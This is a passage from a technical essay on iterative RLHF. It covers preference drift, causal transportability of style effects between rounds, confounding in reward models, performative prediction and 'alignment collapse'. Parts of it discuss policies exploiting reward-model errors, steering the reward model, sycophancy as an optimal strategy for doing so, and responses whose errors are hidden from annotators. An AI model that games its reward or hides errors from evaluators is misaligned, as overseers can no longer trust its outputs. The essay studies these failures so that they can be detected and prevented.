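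Wen and colleagues' data may already partly answer this question. Experts could rate how hard the error in each wrong answer is to spot, then compare how often equally hard-to-spot errors from the two models were accepted. Similar rates would support the second account.

### Training on preferences that drift

Some training methods assume that the rule does change. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give the Bradley–Terry model a reward that depends on the time t of the judgement:

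P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, t) = σ(r(x, y₁, t) − r(x, y₂, t))

Their method, a variant of DPO, trains the policy for the present time T and multiplies the loss on each comparison from an earlier time t by γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the value they used in several experiments, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. A dataset covering 100 equally full time steps then has about the same total weight as 20 time steps at full weight.

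All the drift in the experiments was simulated. In one experiment, a first reward model labelled the comparisons up to a certain date and a second labelled the rest. When the switch came late and the two models disagreed on most pairs, discounting improved accuracy on current preferences by up to 20 points over ordinary DPO. When the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, ordinary DPO did about as well. Real annotators are unlikely to reverse 70% of their judgements between rounds, so the advantage could be small in practice.

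The researchers also assigned comparisons to dates at random or copied the same ones to every date, so the responses stayed similar over time and only the rule changed. In RLHF the policy changes too, and a discount based on age removes old comparisons whether or not their judgements are out of date. If annotators still apply the same rule, the developer loses valid evidence about it.

In the theory behind the method, the recommended γ depends on an upper limit for how far preferences have drifted, which the developer must know in advance. With no drift, γ is 1 and old comparisons keep their full weight. A developer who cannot tell whether the rule or the policy has changed has no sound basis for choosing a lower γ.

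## When a causal graph from one round holds in the next

Before reusing comparisons from round 1 in round 2, a developer has to decide what differs between the rounds. The developer can record this in a causal graph by adding a node called "round", with an arrow to every variable that may behave differently in the new round.

### The round node

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use a selection diagram, which is a causal graph shared by two populations with an extra node to mark where they might differ. The analyst draws an arrow from this node to each variable whose value might be set by a different process in the two populations. A missing arrow is an assumption that the process is the same in both. If the node points to every variable, the analyst has not assumed that any process is the same, and findings from one population cannot be carried over to the other.

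In RLHF the populations are rounds. The round node replaces the policy in the earlier graph and also stands for any other change between rounds, such as new annotators. It points to quality and style, because a new policy writes different responses, and it usually points to the prompt too. The main question is whether it also points to the label. If we leave out that arrow, we assume that annotators apply the same labelling rule in both rounds.

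Pearl and Bareinboim's first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles. New Yorkers are older on average, and age affects how people respond to the treatment. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the analyst can estimate the average effect in New York without repeating the trial, by weighting the Los Angeles effect for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

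The same calculation works for a style effect that depends on the type of prompt. Let do(s) mean that an experimenter sets the style to s by editing, instead of leaving it to the policy. Then

P₂(label | do(s)) = Σₜ P₁(label | do(s), t) · P₂(t)

where t is the type of prompt and the subscripts are rounds. Suppose round 1 annotators prefer the version with a list in 65% of pairs when the user wants instructions and in 40% when the user wants a letter. If the two types of prompt are equally common, lists win 52.5% of the time. If requests for instructions make up 80% of round 2, lists will win 60% of the time, although no annotator would judge any pair differently.

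An effect is transportable if an analyst can calculate it for the second population using all the data on the first, including experiments, but only observational data on the second. The answer must be the same under every model that fits the diagram.

We can use the graph to test whether the effect of style on the label carries over to the next round. We delete the arrows into style, because an experimenter would now be setting it, and hold style fixed. We then look for measured variables that block every remaining route from the round node to the label. If such variables exist, the style effect at fixed values of those variables is the same in both rounds. If the round node points only to style, deleting the arrows into style cuts it off, so a policy that used more lists but changed nothing else would leave the effect of lists unchanged.

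This test can miss some transportable effects. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, and *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) covers arbitrary diagrams. But with either method, the developer still has to decide which arrows to draw. Pearl and Bareinboim assume that the analyst already knows where the populations may differ, and they admit that this takes more knowledge than drawing a graph of one population.

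### When the round changes only measured features

In the simplest case, the round node points to the prompt, quality and style. The developer measures all three, and annotators use the same labelling rule in each round. Conditioning on the prompt and quality then blocks every path from the round to the label, so the labelling rule transfers to the next round. As in the two-feature model, the correlation between style and quality and the apparent effect of style don't transfer.

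A developer can predict the round 2 slope before annotators label anything by applying the rule fitted to round 1 to the new responses, generating simulated labels and calculating the slope on style from them. For pairs of one old and one new response in the two-feature model, the predicted slope on the utility scale would be 0.63, up from 0.30. If the slope from the real labels matches, the increase needs no further explanation. If the slope from the real labels is 0.9, either the rule has changed or the graph leaves out something important. A match doesn't prove that the rule and graph still hold, because two changes could cancel out, but the check needs no extra labels.

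The prediction also depends on overlap, the condition that every relevant combination of features occurs in the data. No dataset contains every possible response, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the condition to the underlying features of responses instead of their exact wording. If those features include everything that affects preferences, and no hidden trait of the annotators affects both the texts they see and their choices, the labels on old pairs predict the labels on new pairs with the same features. Even then, overlap can be limited. Complete answers are rarely short, for example, so the data may contain few short, complete answers.

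To measure how much thin overlap harms reward models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used responses from UltraFeedback with scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They labelled each pair by a fixed rule that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and following instructions at ¾. The reward models received a numerical representation of the text but not the scores. The researchers trained them on sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the differences in the two scores. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation, and on a shifted set with a correlation of −0.8, where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

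| Correlation in training data | Pairs in which the two scores conflict (if normally distributed) | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The labelling rule was the same throughout, so none of the decline comes from a change in what determines the labels. Only pairs with conflicting scores show directly how annotators weigh one feature against the other, and these pairs become scarce as the correlation rises. Even the model trained at zero correlation lost 4.8 points on the shifted test, so the test is also harder in itself. The model trained at a correlation of 0.9 lost 9.8 points, so the training correlation accounts for about half of that loss.

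A developer who tested only on new pairs from the same round would see accuracy fall by 1.7 points across the table and miss the drop of 6.7 points in the last column. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is a realistic case. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem as statistical, since with unlimited data a model could separate the two features even at a correlation of 0.9. Both features are aspects of quality, so the result is only indirect evidence about style.

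An earlier experiment with simulated robots shows how much damage poor overlap can do once a policy optimises the learned reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between robot movements, labelled using a known true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

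| Task | Reward model accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task's training data, the spoon nearly always stayed in front of the person's face, so moving it towards the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the policy carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

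Fresh comparisons did not solve the problem in a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues. They sampled ten movements from the newest policy, added comparisons involving those movements to the data, and updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 repetitions, the reward model still predicted preferences well, but the policy still performed poorly. Although robot movements are very different from text, the result is a reason to check overlap in each round instead of assuming that on-policy data will provide it.

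### When part of quality is unmeasured

Suppose the developer checks whether a program passes its tests but not whether the code is readable. Readability affects the label, and a new policy may write more or less readable code. The round can then affect the label through readability, and adjusting for the measured variables can't block that path. The apparent style effect may therefore change even though the causal effects on the label have not.

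The two-feature model can show how much partial measurement helps. Suppose quality is the sum of two independent parts that each account for half of the variance in quality, and the analyst measures only one. Annotators care about both parts equally, and the direct style effect is 0.3 throughout. The table gives the slope on style after adjusting for whatever the analyst has measured.

| Quality the analyst measures | Both responses from the first policy | One old and one new response (KL penalty, β = 1) | Both responses from the best-of-3 policy |
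|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

Measuring half of quality removes a little over half of the error in the third column and slightly less than half in the last. All three analysts get the right answer in round 1, so the results from that round don't show that an important part of quality is missing.

Proxies for quality cause a similar problem. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers know people's language skills but not their age, which determines how they respond to a treatment. Language skills differ between the two cities. If people in both cities are the same age but New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the average effect is the same in both. If New Yorkers are older, the average effect may differ. Both explanations fit the same data on skills, treatment and outcomes, so the analyst needs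 outside knowledge to choose between them.

An automatic quality score is a proxy for quality, and the relation between the two may weaken once developers train a policy to score well. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a medical parallel. When cholesterol turns out to predict heart disease, drug companies look for ways to lower cholesterol, and this can change how treatment and cholesterol are related.

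Tien and colleagues also hid the information about the food from the reward model in a version of the feeding task where the learned reward had worked well. The success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information hidden, so only the reward model needed it.

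### When the labelling rule changes

If annotators apply a new rule in round 2, the causal graph has an arrow from the round node to the label, and the weights from round 1 do not transfer. A developer who measures quality in round 2 can still estimate the style effect from that round alone. Pearl and Bareinboim call this trivial transportability because the estimate uses nothing from the first population.

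A selection diagram needs an arrow to the label if either the annotators' rule or the mix of unmeasured factors behind the label has changed. Wen and colleagues' results could reflect a changed rule or better-hidden errors, and the diagram would show both with the same arrow unless the developer measures how well errors are hidden and adds that to the graph.

Data from an earlier round can sometimes still be used if there are records of who labelled each pair. Suppose the direct style effect is 0.1 for one team of annotators and 0.5 for another. If each team labels half of round 1, the average effect is 0.30. If the second team labels 80% of round 2, the average rises to 0.42. When the team is a measured variable, the effect estimated for each team in round 1 still holds in round 2, and only the teams' shares of the labels change. Without these records, a developer would see the average effect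 change and not know why.

New instructions are harder to handle, especially when the prompts change too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with Anthropic's public data, adding synthetic labels so that every prompt had one judgement of helpfulness and one of harmlessness. They varied how often the annotator's objective matched the original purpose of the prompt. The simplest reward model predicted judgements on mismatched prompts with 60.0% accuracy when the two matched half of the time, but only 54.9% when they always matched.

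Training a model to disregard the type of prompt raised accuracy on mismatched prompts from 55.9% to 58.9% when 90% of the training prompts matched. When all of them matched, this training didn't help, and accuracy was 53.5%. A better model can therefore compensate for limited overlap, but not for a complete lack of it. A developer who rewrites the instructions should keep some of the old prompts, so that the data contain both sets of instructions for similar requests.

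### When a feature did not vary before

If no response in round 1 contains a table, the data cannot show whether annotators like tables. Any method based on associations will omit the arrow from tables to the label, because a feature that never varies cannot be associated with anything. When the round 2 policy starts using tables, an arrow seems to appear, but annotators may already have had this preference in round 1.

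Zhang and colleagues came close to this case when they removed every list from UltraFeedback. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for or against lists, but when two responses were identical except for a list, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the list about 76% of the time. GPT-4 had labelled the dataset, though with detailed instructions that probably weakened its preference for formatting. The reward model's lack of preference was therefore poor evidence about its labeller's preferences.

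Features can also stop varying, as lists nearly did by round 4 in the earlier example. A graph fitted to that round alone might lose an arrow that round 1 showed clearly. A developer should mark such arrows as unknown, because leaving them out would mean assuming there is no effect.

### How causal discovery can delete a real arrow

So far the developer has drawn the graph from knowledge of how the data arose. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer it from the data instead. Many of them start with a link between every pair of variables and remove a link if the two variables are independent, either overall or when other variables are held fixed.

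This works only if every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph, an assumption called faithfulness. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example that violates it. One unit of X raises Y by α, one unit of Y raises Z by β, and one unit of X also directly lowers Z by αβ. X affects Z along two routes, but the effects cancel exactly, so X and Z are independent.

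*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) includes an example by Hesslow. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they prevent pregnancy, which can also cause it. If the two effects are equally strong, women who take the pill get thrombosis no more often than other women.

In the two-feature model, the selection effect of −0.28 after best-of-3 training almost cancels the direct style effect of 0.30, leaving an apparent effect of 0.02. An analyst would need roughly 100,000 comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing this effect from zero at the 5% significance level. Under the first policy, a few hundred would be enough. With a typical dataset, the algorithm would probably remove the link between style and the label from the graph.

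The algorithm might then get the rest of the graph wrong too. Style and the label look independent overall but are related when quality is held fixed, which is the pattern two separate causes of quality would produce. So it would draw arrows from both style and the label to quality, even though an annotator's choice can't change the response.

A developer can rule this out by constraining the algorithm to put the label last in the causal order. Style and the label are related at fixed quality, and no graph with that order can explain the relation without an arrow from style to the label, so the developer can detect the mistake. The check requires a measure of quality, because style and the label look unrelated without one.

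In a finite dataset, near-cancellation is enough to cause this problem, even if effects rarely cancel exactly. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) shows that exact cancellations form surfaces in the space of possible effect sizes. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a stricter assumption, strong faithfulness, which also excludes the region close to these surfaces by requiring every correlation that the graph implies to exceed some minimum. Zhao (2026) points out in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* that strong faithfulness excludes a large part of the space. In the best-of-3 example, the correlation between style and utility differences is only 0.018.

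The cancellation can happen without an unlucky choice of numbers. With best-of-n training, the apparent effect is already slightly negative (−0.04) at n = 4. If the effect changes gradually from positive to negative as the policy is trained, it must pass through zero, and a developer could easily collect a round of comparisons near that point.

Confidence intervals may not reveal the mistake. Zhao notes that when an arrow is weak, intervals calculated as if the learned graph were correct contain the true effect less often than they should. How serious this is depends on which arrow is weak. Zhao's simplest example, translated to RLHF, has two possible graphs, one in which style affects quality, as when a list makes an answer clearer, and one in which quality affects style. Suppose random instructions to use lists help determine which graph is correct. If the link between style and quality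 is weak, the two graphs imply similar effects. If the instructions barely change the use of lists, the implied effects can differ by a fixed amount, and no valid interval can keep shrinking as data accumulate. Zhao proves this for linear models with normally distributed variables, so it applies to preference labels only by analogy.

### A test with edited responses

Experiments avoid much of this difficulty because the developer sets the style of each response. In each round, the developer takes a sample of responses, makes a second version of each that differs only in style, and asks annotators to choose between the two. The developer assigns the pairs to annotators at random, so that experts do not see more of the technical answers, and also randomises which version comes first. Mixing these pairs with ordinary comparisons makes annotators less likely to notice the test.

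The test should include pairs of edited responses from round 1, which annotators judge again in round 2, and pairs of edited responses from the new policy.

| Effect in old pairs | Effect in new pairs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in round 1 | Same as in old pairs | The direct style effect has not changed |
| Same as in round 1 | Different from old pairs | Annotators apply the same rule, but the style effect depends on the prompt or on something else in the response |
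| Different from round 1 | Either | The labelling rule has changed |

Editing responses also provides variation that the policy no longer produces. Even when nearly every unedited response has a list, each edited pair compares a version with a list to one without.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran one such test but did not repeat it over several rounds. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement and vagueness, using 100 edited pairs for each feature and three judgements per pair, with ties allowed. In ordinary training data, when only one response had the feature, annotators had chosen the formatted answer 65.5% of the time and the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, each feature's correlation with human preference was much higher than in the training data for formatting, lower for jargon, and similar for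 the other three.

The researchers suggest that annotators notice a feature more easily when nothing else differs. If so, edited pairs may overstate how much formatting matters in ordinary comparisons. This overstatement is less of a problem when comparing rounds, because the features stand out equally in both.

Detecting a change between rounds takes many more judgements than detecting an effect within one. Suppose the direct effect of one extra unit of style doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. At equal quality, the more stylised version would then win 64.57% of the time instead of 57.44%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, the number of independent judgements needed in each round is

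n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.5744 and p₂ = 0.6457, n is about 730. At the $1 per judgement that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid for most features, this would cost $730 per feature in each round, before platform fees. A smaller change, from 0.3 to 0.4, would need about 6,500 judgements in each round. With 300 judgements per round, the size of Bharadwaj and colleagues' studies, the test could reliably detect only a change of about 11 percentage points.

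The formula assumes that judgements are independent, which they are not if a few people make most of them. If tastes vary as widely as Caoui's estimates for bold text suggest, the average weights of two randomly chosen teams of 20 would typically differ by about 0.2, which is most of the 0.3 change the test is meant to detect. A developer should therefore ask the same people to judge the pairs in both rounds, or spread the work over hundreds of annotators, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

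The main objection to the test is that edits can also change quality. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer answer adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions a stress hormone. An annotator might prefer it for the extra information, not the length. Automatically removing bold text is less likely to change quality, so the test is more reliable for formatting than for length or tone.

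Language models also make unrequested changes when they rewrite a text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that a model told to change only the sentiment of a text nearly always corrected its typing errors as well. They therefore rewrite twice. To test the effect of lists, for example, a developer has a model add a list to a response without one, then remove it in a second rewrite. The developer compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Both rewrites have had their errors corrected, so the corrections should no longer affect the result.

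Reber and colleagues prove that this two-rewrite procedure correctly estimates a feature's average effect on a reward model's score under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on whether the model is adding or removing the feature, and they must affect the score independently of that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same procedure to make pairs for human annotators. It cannot correct for changes that depend on the direction of the edit. If lists make an answer easier to follow, adding one improves clarity and removing it reduces clarity, so the difference remains after two rewrites. The developer has to decide before the test whether such clarity counts as style or quality.

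The objection is weaker when the developer compares rounds using the same edited pairs. Any accidental difference in quality is then the same in both rounds and largely cancels out, unless annotators have begun to weigh quality differently. Suppose an edit accidentally adds 0.2 units of quality, and the weight on quality falls from 1 to 0.5. The edited version's advantage shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, and its win rate from 62% to 60%, although annotators like the style as much as before. To detect this, the developer can include some pairs with the same style but a known difference in quality, such as an answer with and without a factual error, and use them to measure the weight on quality in each round.

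## What happens when the reward model is retrained on its own policy's outputs

If the round 1 reward model overrates style, the policy trained on it writes more stylised responses. Annotators compare these, and the developer fits a new reward model to their choices. The new comparisons may correct the error, because annotators now see responses with too much style. They may also entrench the error, for instance if nearly every response has the same style or if annotators have come to expect that style.

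### Predictions that change their own data

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make themselves less accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey with the same main title, mention traffic forecasts that send drivers onto a quiet road, which then fills up.

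The theory describes this with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that appear after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. Retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one caused:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is a stable point if retraining on the data it causes returns the same model. It is an optimal point if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data it causes. Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction changes the coin's bias. Retraining sets θ to μ + εθ, which is stable at μ/(1 − ε), but the squared error is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both 0.2, the stable value is 0.25 and the optimal value is 0.33. The optimal model slightly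 exaggerates the bias, which makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point contain no evidence against the model even when a better one exists. A developer can check stability by retraining once. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have caused.

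In RLHF, the reward model is the predictor, and deploying it means optimising a policy against it. The distribution map links each reward model to the comparison data that results from deploying it. The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of earlier rounds. RLHF meets this assumption only if every round starts from the same policy with the same reference and the annotators do not change. Iterative DPO violates it by carrying the policy and the reference forward from one round to the next.

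Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little enough when the model changes. The last condition is doubtful in RLHF, where optimisation is meant to change the responses.

### Retraining a flexible reward model

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses retraining when the model's influence is strong. If h is the deployed predictor, the average outcome for an input x is

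αf*(x) + βh(x)

The stable signal f* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video when the outcome is how long people watch it. The second term is the model's influence on the outcome, as when a platform gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time. β is the strength of this feedback, not the KL coefficient, which is written λ below.

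Each round minimises the squared error plus a penalty δf(x)² that shrinks the predictions. If the average outcome at x is m, the best prediction a minimises (a − m)² + δa², so a = m/(1 + δ). Substituting the formula for the average outcome gives

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

The fixed point is αf*/(1 + δ − β), and each round multiplies the distance from it by β/(1 + δ). Retraining that starts away from the fixed point therefore converges if and only if |β| < 1 + δ. A developer can offset strong positive feedback by raising δ. The predictions then converge to a scaled-down copy of f*, which still ranks the inputs correctly.

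Hardt gives the example of a click that depends 90% on the platform's own ranking and 10% on the item's quality. With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, retraining converges to f* itself, but slowly. About 59% of the initial error would remain after five rounds, the number of policies in the Llama 2 programme.

The frequency of x does not appear in this derivation. A new policy can make some inputs more common and others rarer, but this only multiplies the loss at x by a positive weight, which does not change the best prediction at x. This result requires a reward model flexible enough to fit the true relation, because a rigid one has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others. It also requires common support, which means that the inputs possible in one round are also possible in the others.

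Hardt proves a similar result for logistic loss, which Bradley–Terry reward models use. If the log-odds of the label equal a fixed part plus a linear function of the deployed predictor, the update has the same form.

Hardt does not apply the result to RLHF rounds, but we can infer from it what would happen there. If the labelling rule is fixed, a new policy changes which pairs appear but not how annotators label a given pair. The feedback β is then zero, and the fixed part is the difference in the annotators' utility between the two responses. A sufficiently flexible reward model with unlimited data would recover that utility in one round, however wrong the previous one was. In the two-feature model, a reward of Q + S in round 1 would become Q + 0.3S in round 2.

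However, the stable signal here is whatever annotators reliably prefer, which is not the same as quality. It includes the 0.3 points they give for style and their approval of wrong answers with well-hidden errors. Retraining can make the reward model better at predicting what annotators prefer, but it can't correct their mistakes.

Limited data are another obstacle. Optimisation with a KL penalty never reduces a response's probability to exactly zero, so common support holds in theory. In practice, when a style becomes very common, few pairs may differ in it, as in the earlier example of lists. Hardt also analyses retraining on one example at a time, with squared loss and a constant step size. The bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the smallest amount of variation in any combination of features. If lists were the limiting feature, the bound would become about five times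 as large when the share of pairs that differ in list use fell from 42% to 8%.

### A reward model that is too simple

A rigid reward model can create feedback even when annotators never change. Suppose that they like some style but not too much, with a utility of S − S²/4. This peaks at S = 2, two standard deviations above the first policy's average. The reward model can only add a fixed number of points, b, for each unit of style. If both responses in a pair come from a policy with average style d and a variance of 1, the best-fitting slope on the utility scale is

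b = 1 − d/2

Each round then optimises the first policy again with a KL coefficient of λ, which moves average style to d = b/λ. Together these give

bₜ₊₁ = 1 − bₜ/(2λ)

This is Hardt's update with a feedback coefficient of −1/(2λ), although the labelling rule is fixed. The update converges only if λ is above 0.5. The table shows the slope the reward model learns in each round.

| KL coefficient and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
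|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, newest comparisons only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| λ = 0.25, newest comparisons only | 1 | −1 | 3 | −5 | No limit |
| λ = 0.25, equal numbers from every round so far | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the second row, the first round of optimisation moves average style to 4, well past the annotators' ideal. They now prefer the plainer of two responses, so the next reward model penalises style and the policy overshoots in the other direction. A reward model with a squared style term would have fitted all four rounds with the same coefficients, although a developer who saw the style effect reverse in every round might suspect the annotators of inconsistency.

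If the developer also uses the latest policy as the reference, with λ = 0.25 and only the newest comparisons, average style alternates between 4 and 0 indefinitely. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO, when the learned policy feeds back into both the sampling and the reference. Some parameter choices make the policy oscillate persistently or lose nearly all its variety, while others guarantee stability. The paper extends the analysis to DPO.

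The value in the last row of the table stabilizes because the older comparisons keep one extreme policy from determining the whole fit. Consistent with this, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves more generally that using data from earlier rounds of retraining allows convergence on a broader class of problems. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead uses importance weighting, which gives more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's outputs.

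### Alignment collapse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They treat iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader because its responses become training data for the reward model, which is the follower. An optimiser with perfect foresight would choose the policy that scores best after the reward model has been retrained on that policy's responses.

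Gauthier and colleagues show that such an optimiser would maximise an effective reward:

effective reward(y) = r(y) + ⟨g, I(y)⟩

I(y) describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if response y became slightly more common in its training data. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that would most increase the average reward of the policy's responses. Their inner product, the steering term, measures how much training the reward model on y would raise or lower that average. Standard RLHF omits this term because it treats the reward model as fixed during policy optimisation.

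Retraining a reward model on its own policy's outputs can lead to a failure called alignment collapse. Optimisation increases the reward whether the gain comes from true utility or from an error in the reward model, so it moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy is producing responses of a kind the reward model has little data on, and the next round of optimisation exploits new errors there.

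Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to the reward. The exact term requires inverting a very large matrix, so the approximation considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. For a reward model trained with squared error on single responses, the correction is proportional to

−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

U(y) is the true utility of y, and the last factor measures how easily training changes the score of y. Retraining lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises the reward of underrated ones.

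The exact steering term does not guarantee this, because it could favour a response that causes the next reward model to overrate the policy's other responses. Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model towards such overestimates. The case for FPO therefore rests more on the approximate correction and the experiments than on the general benefits of foresight.

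True utility is unknown in practice, so a proposed "lookahead" variant compares a response's scores from the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest update lowered the score, the earlier version had probably overrated the response.

### Evidence from toy models and Llama

In the first toy experiment, a response was a list of 50 numbers. The ideal response had the value 2 in three positions and 0 in the other 47, and utility fell sharply with distance from it. The reward model was linear, so it could not represent a peak. Over 300 iterations, standard training increasingly moved the policy along the 47 irrelevant dimensions and true utility fell, while FPO came close to the ideal.

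A proposition about an idealised version of this experiment explains the failure. In each round, the policy gives the single best response under the current reward. Training on that response can rescale the reward model's weights but not change their proportions. A reward model that began with equal weights on quality and style would keep them equal, whatever annotators preferred, and the policy would settle past the best point in that direction. The reward model in this example is too simple, but the data also lack any variation that could separate quality from style. A policy that wrote varied responses would provide some.

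The second toy experiment used ten dimensions and a neural network with two layers of 32 units as the reward model. It ran for 4,000 iterations, training the reward model on the latest 50 responses. Standard training approached the ideal at first and then drifted away, while FPO reached it, with similar results across five random seeds. Without FPO, widening both layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping every past response let the policy approach the ideal. Increasing the number of stored responses from one to 500 did not reliably help.

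In both toy experiments, the FPO correction contained the true utility, so it gave the policy information that standard training lacked. The experiments show that the correction works when the true utility is known, but not how much of the improvement comes from foresight.

Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy generated eight responses of up to 32 tokens to one prompt and was trained to imitate the response with the highest score. The reward model was a pretrained network in which only the final layer could change. Preferences came from a frozen copy of the starting model instead of from humans, and it tended to prefer the response to which it assigned a higher probability per token. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA,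 a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with known preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with known preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Only the lookahead version could be used when the true preferences are unknown, and its advantage is small. The p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was trained only once.

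The larger advantage in the first row is hard to attribute to foresight. The version with known preferences favours responses to which the frozen starting model assigns high probability, so its policy may have stayed closer to that model. The comparisons do not include the starting model, so they cannot rule this out or show whether standard training had made the answers worse. Length also could not drift much under the 32-token limit.

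### Why the two analyses disagree

Hardt and Gauthier and colleagues make different assumptions about both the feedback and the model that learns from it.

| | Hardt | Gauthier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What deployment changes | Which inputs appear and what outcomes they have | Which responses appear, with true utility fixed |
| What the predictor can represent | The true relation | In the cases of collapse, less than the true utility |
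| Data for retraining | Unlimited, with common support | In the toy experiments, mostly recent responses from a narrow region |
| Measure of success | The predictor approaches the stable signal | The policy's responses have high true utility |

The true utility never changes in Gauthier and colleagues' experiments, so the feedback β, in Hardt's terms, is zero. Hardt's result then implies that a flexible predictor with enough varied data would recover the true utility after one complete retraining. The experiments are compatible with this, since a wider network and a full history each brought standard training closer to Hardt's assumptions and reduced the collapse. A production reward model with billions of parameters probably has enough capacity, but capacity does not make up for missing variation in the responses.

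Even when retraining works, the correction comes one round late, because the policy has already optimised the old reward. Consistent with this, reward model accuracy dropped on each new batch in Meta's social chat programme.

Some researchers regard these temporary errors as useful. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) argues that maximising the reward exposes the reward model's mistakes and so produces informative examples for retraining it, if the KL penalty is not too strong and the reward model's loss responds to those mistakes. In a five-round experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a bias grew in the early rounds, and retraining later suppressed it but also lowered response quality.

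### When annotators' tastes follow the policy

Feedback is no longer zero if annotators come to like what the policy shows them. Suppose exposure strengthens their taste for style but not for quality, so their weight on quality stays at 1 while their weight on style becomes 0.3 plus half the style weight in the last reward model. If the first reward model is Q + S, the next ones have style weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, approaching 0.6. This limit is below the first model's mistaken weight of 1, but it is twice the annotators' original weight of 0.3. The style weight also approaches 0.6 if the first reward model starts with the correct weight of 0.3.

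If exposure had strengthened both tastes in the same way, both weights would have doubled and the ranking of responses would not have changed. In this case, Hardt's model recovers the direction of the stable signal. Hardt also shows that when feedback differs between inputs, the stable point need not have the same direction as f*.

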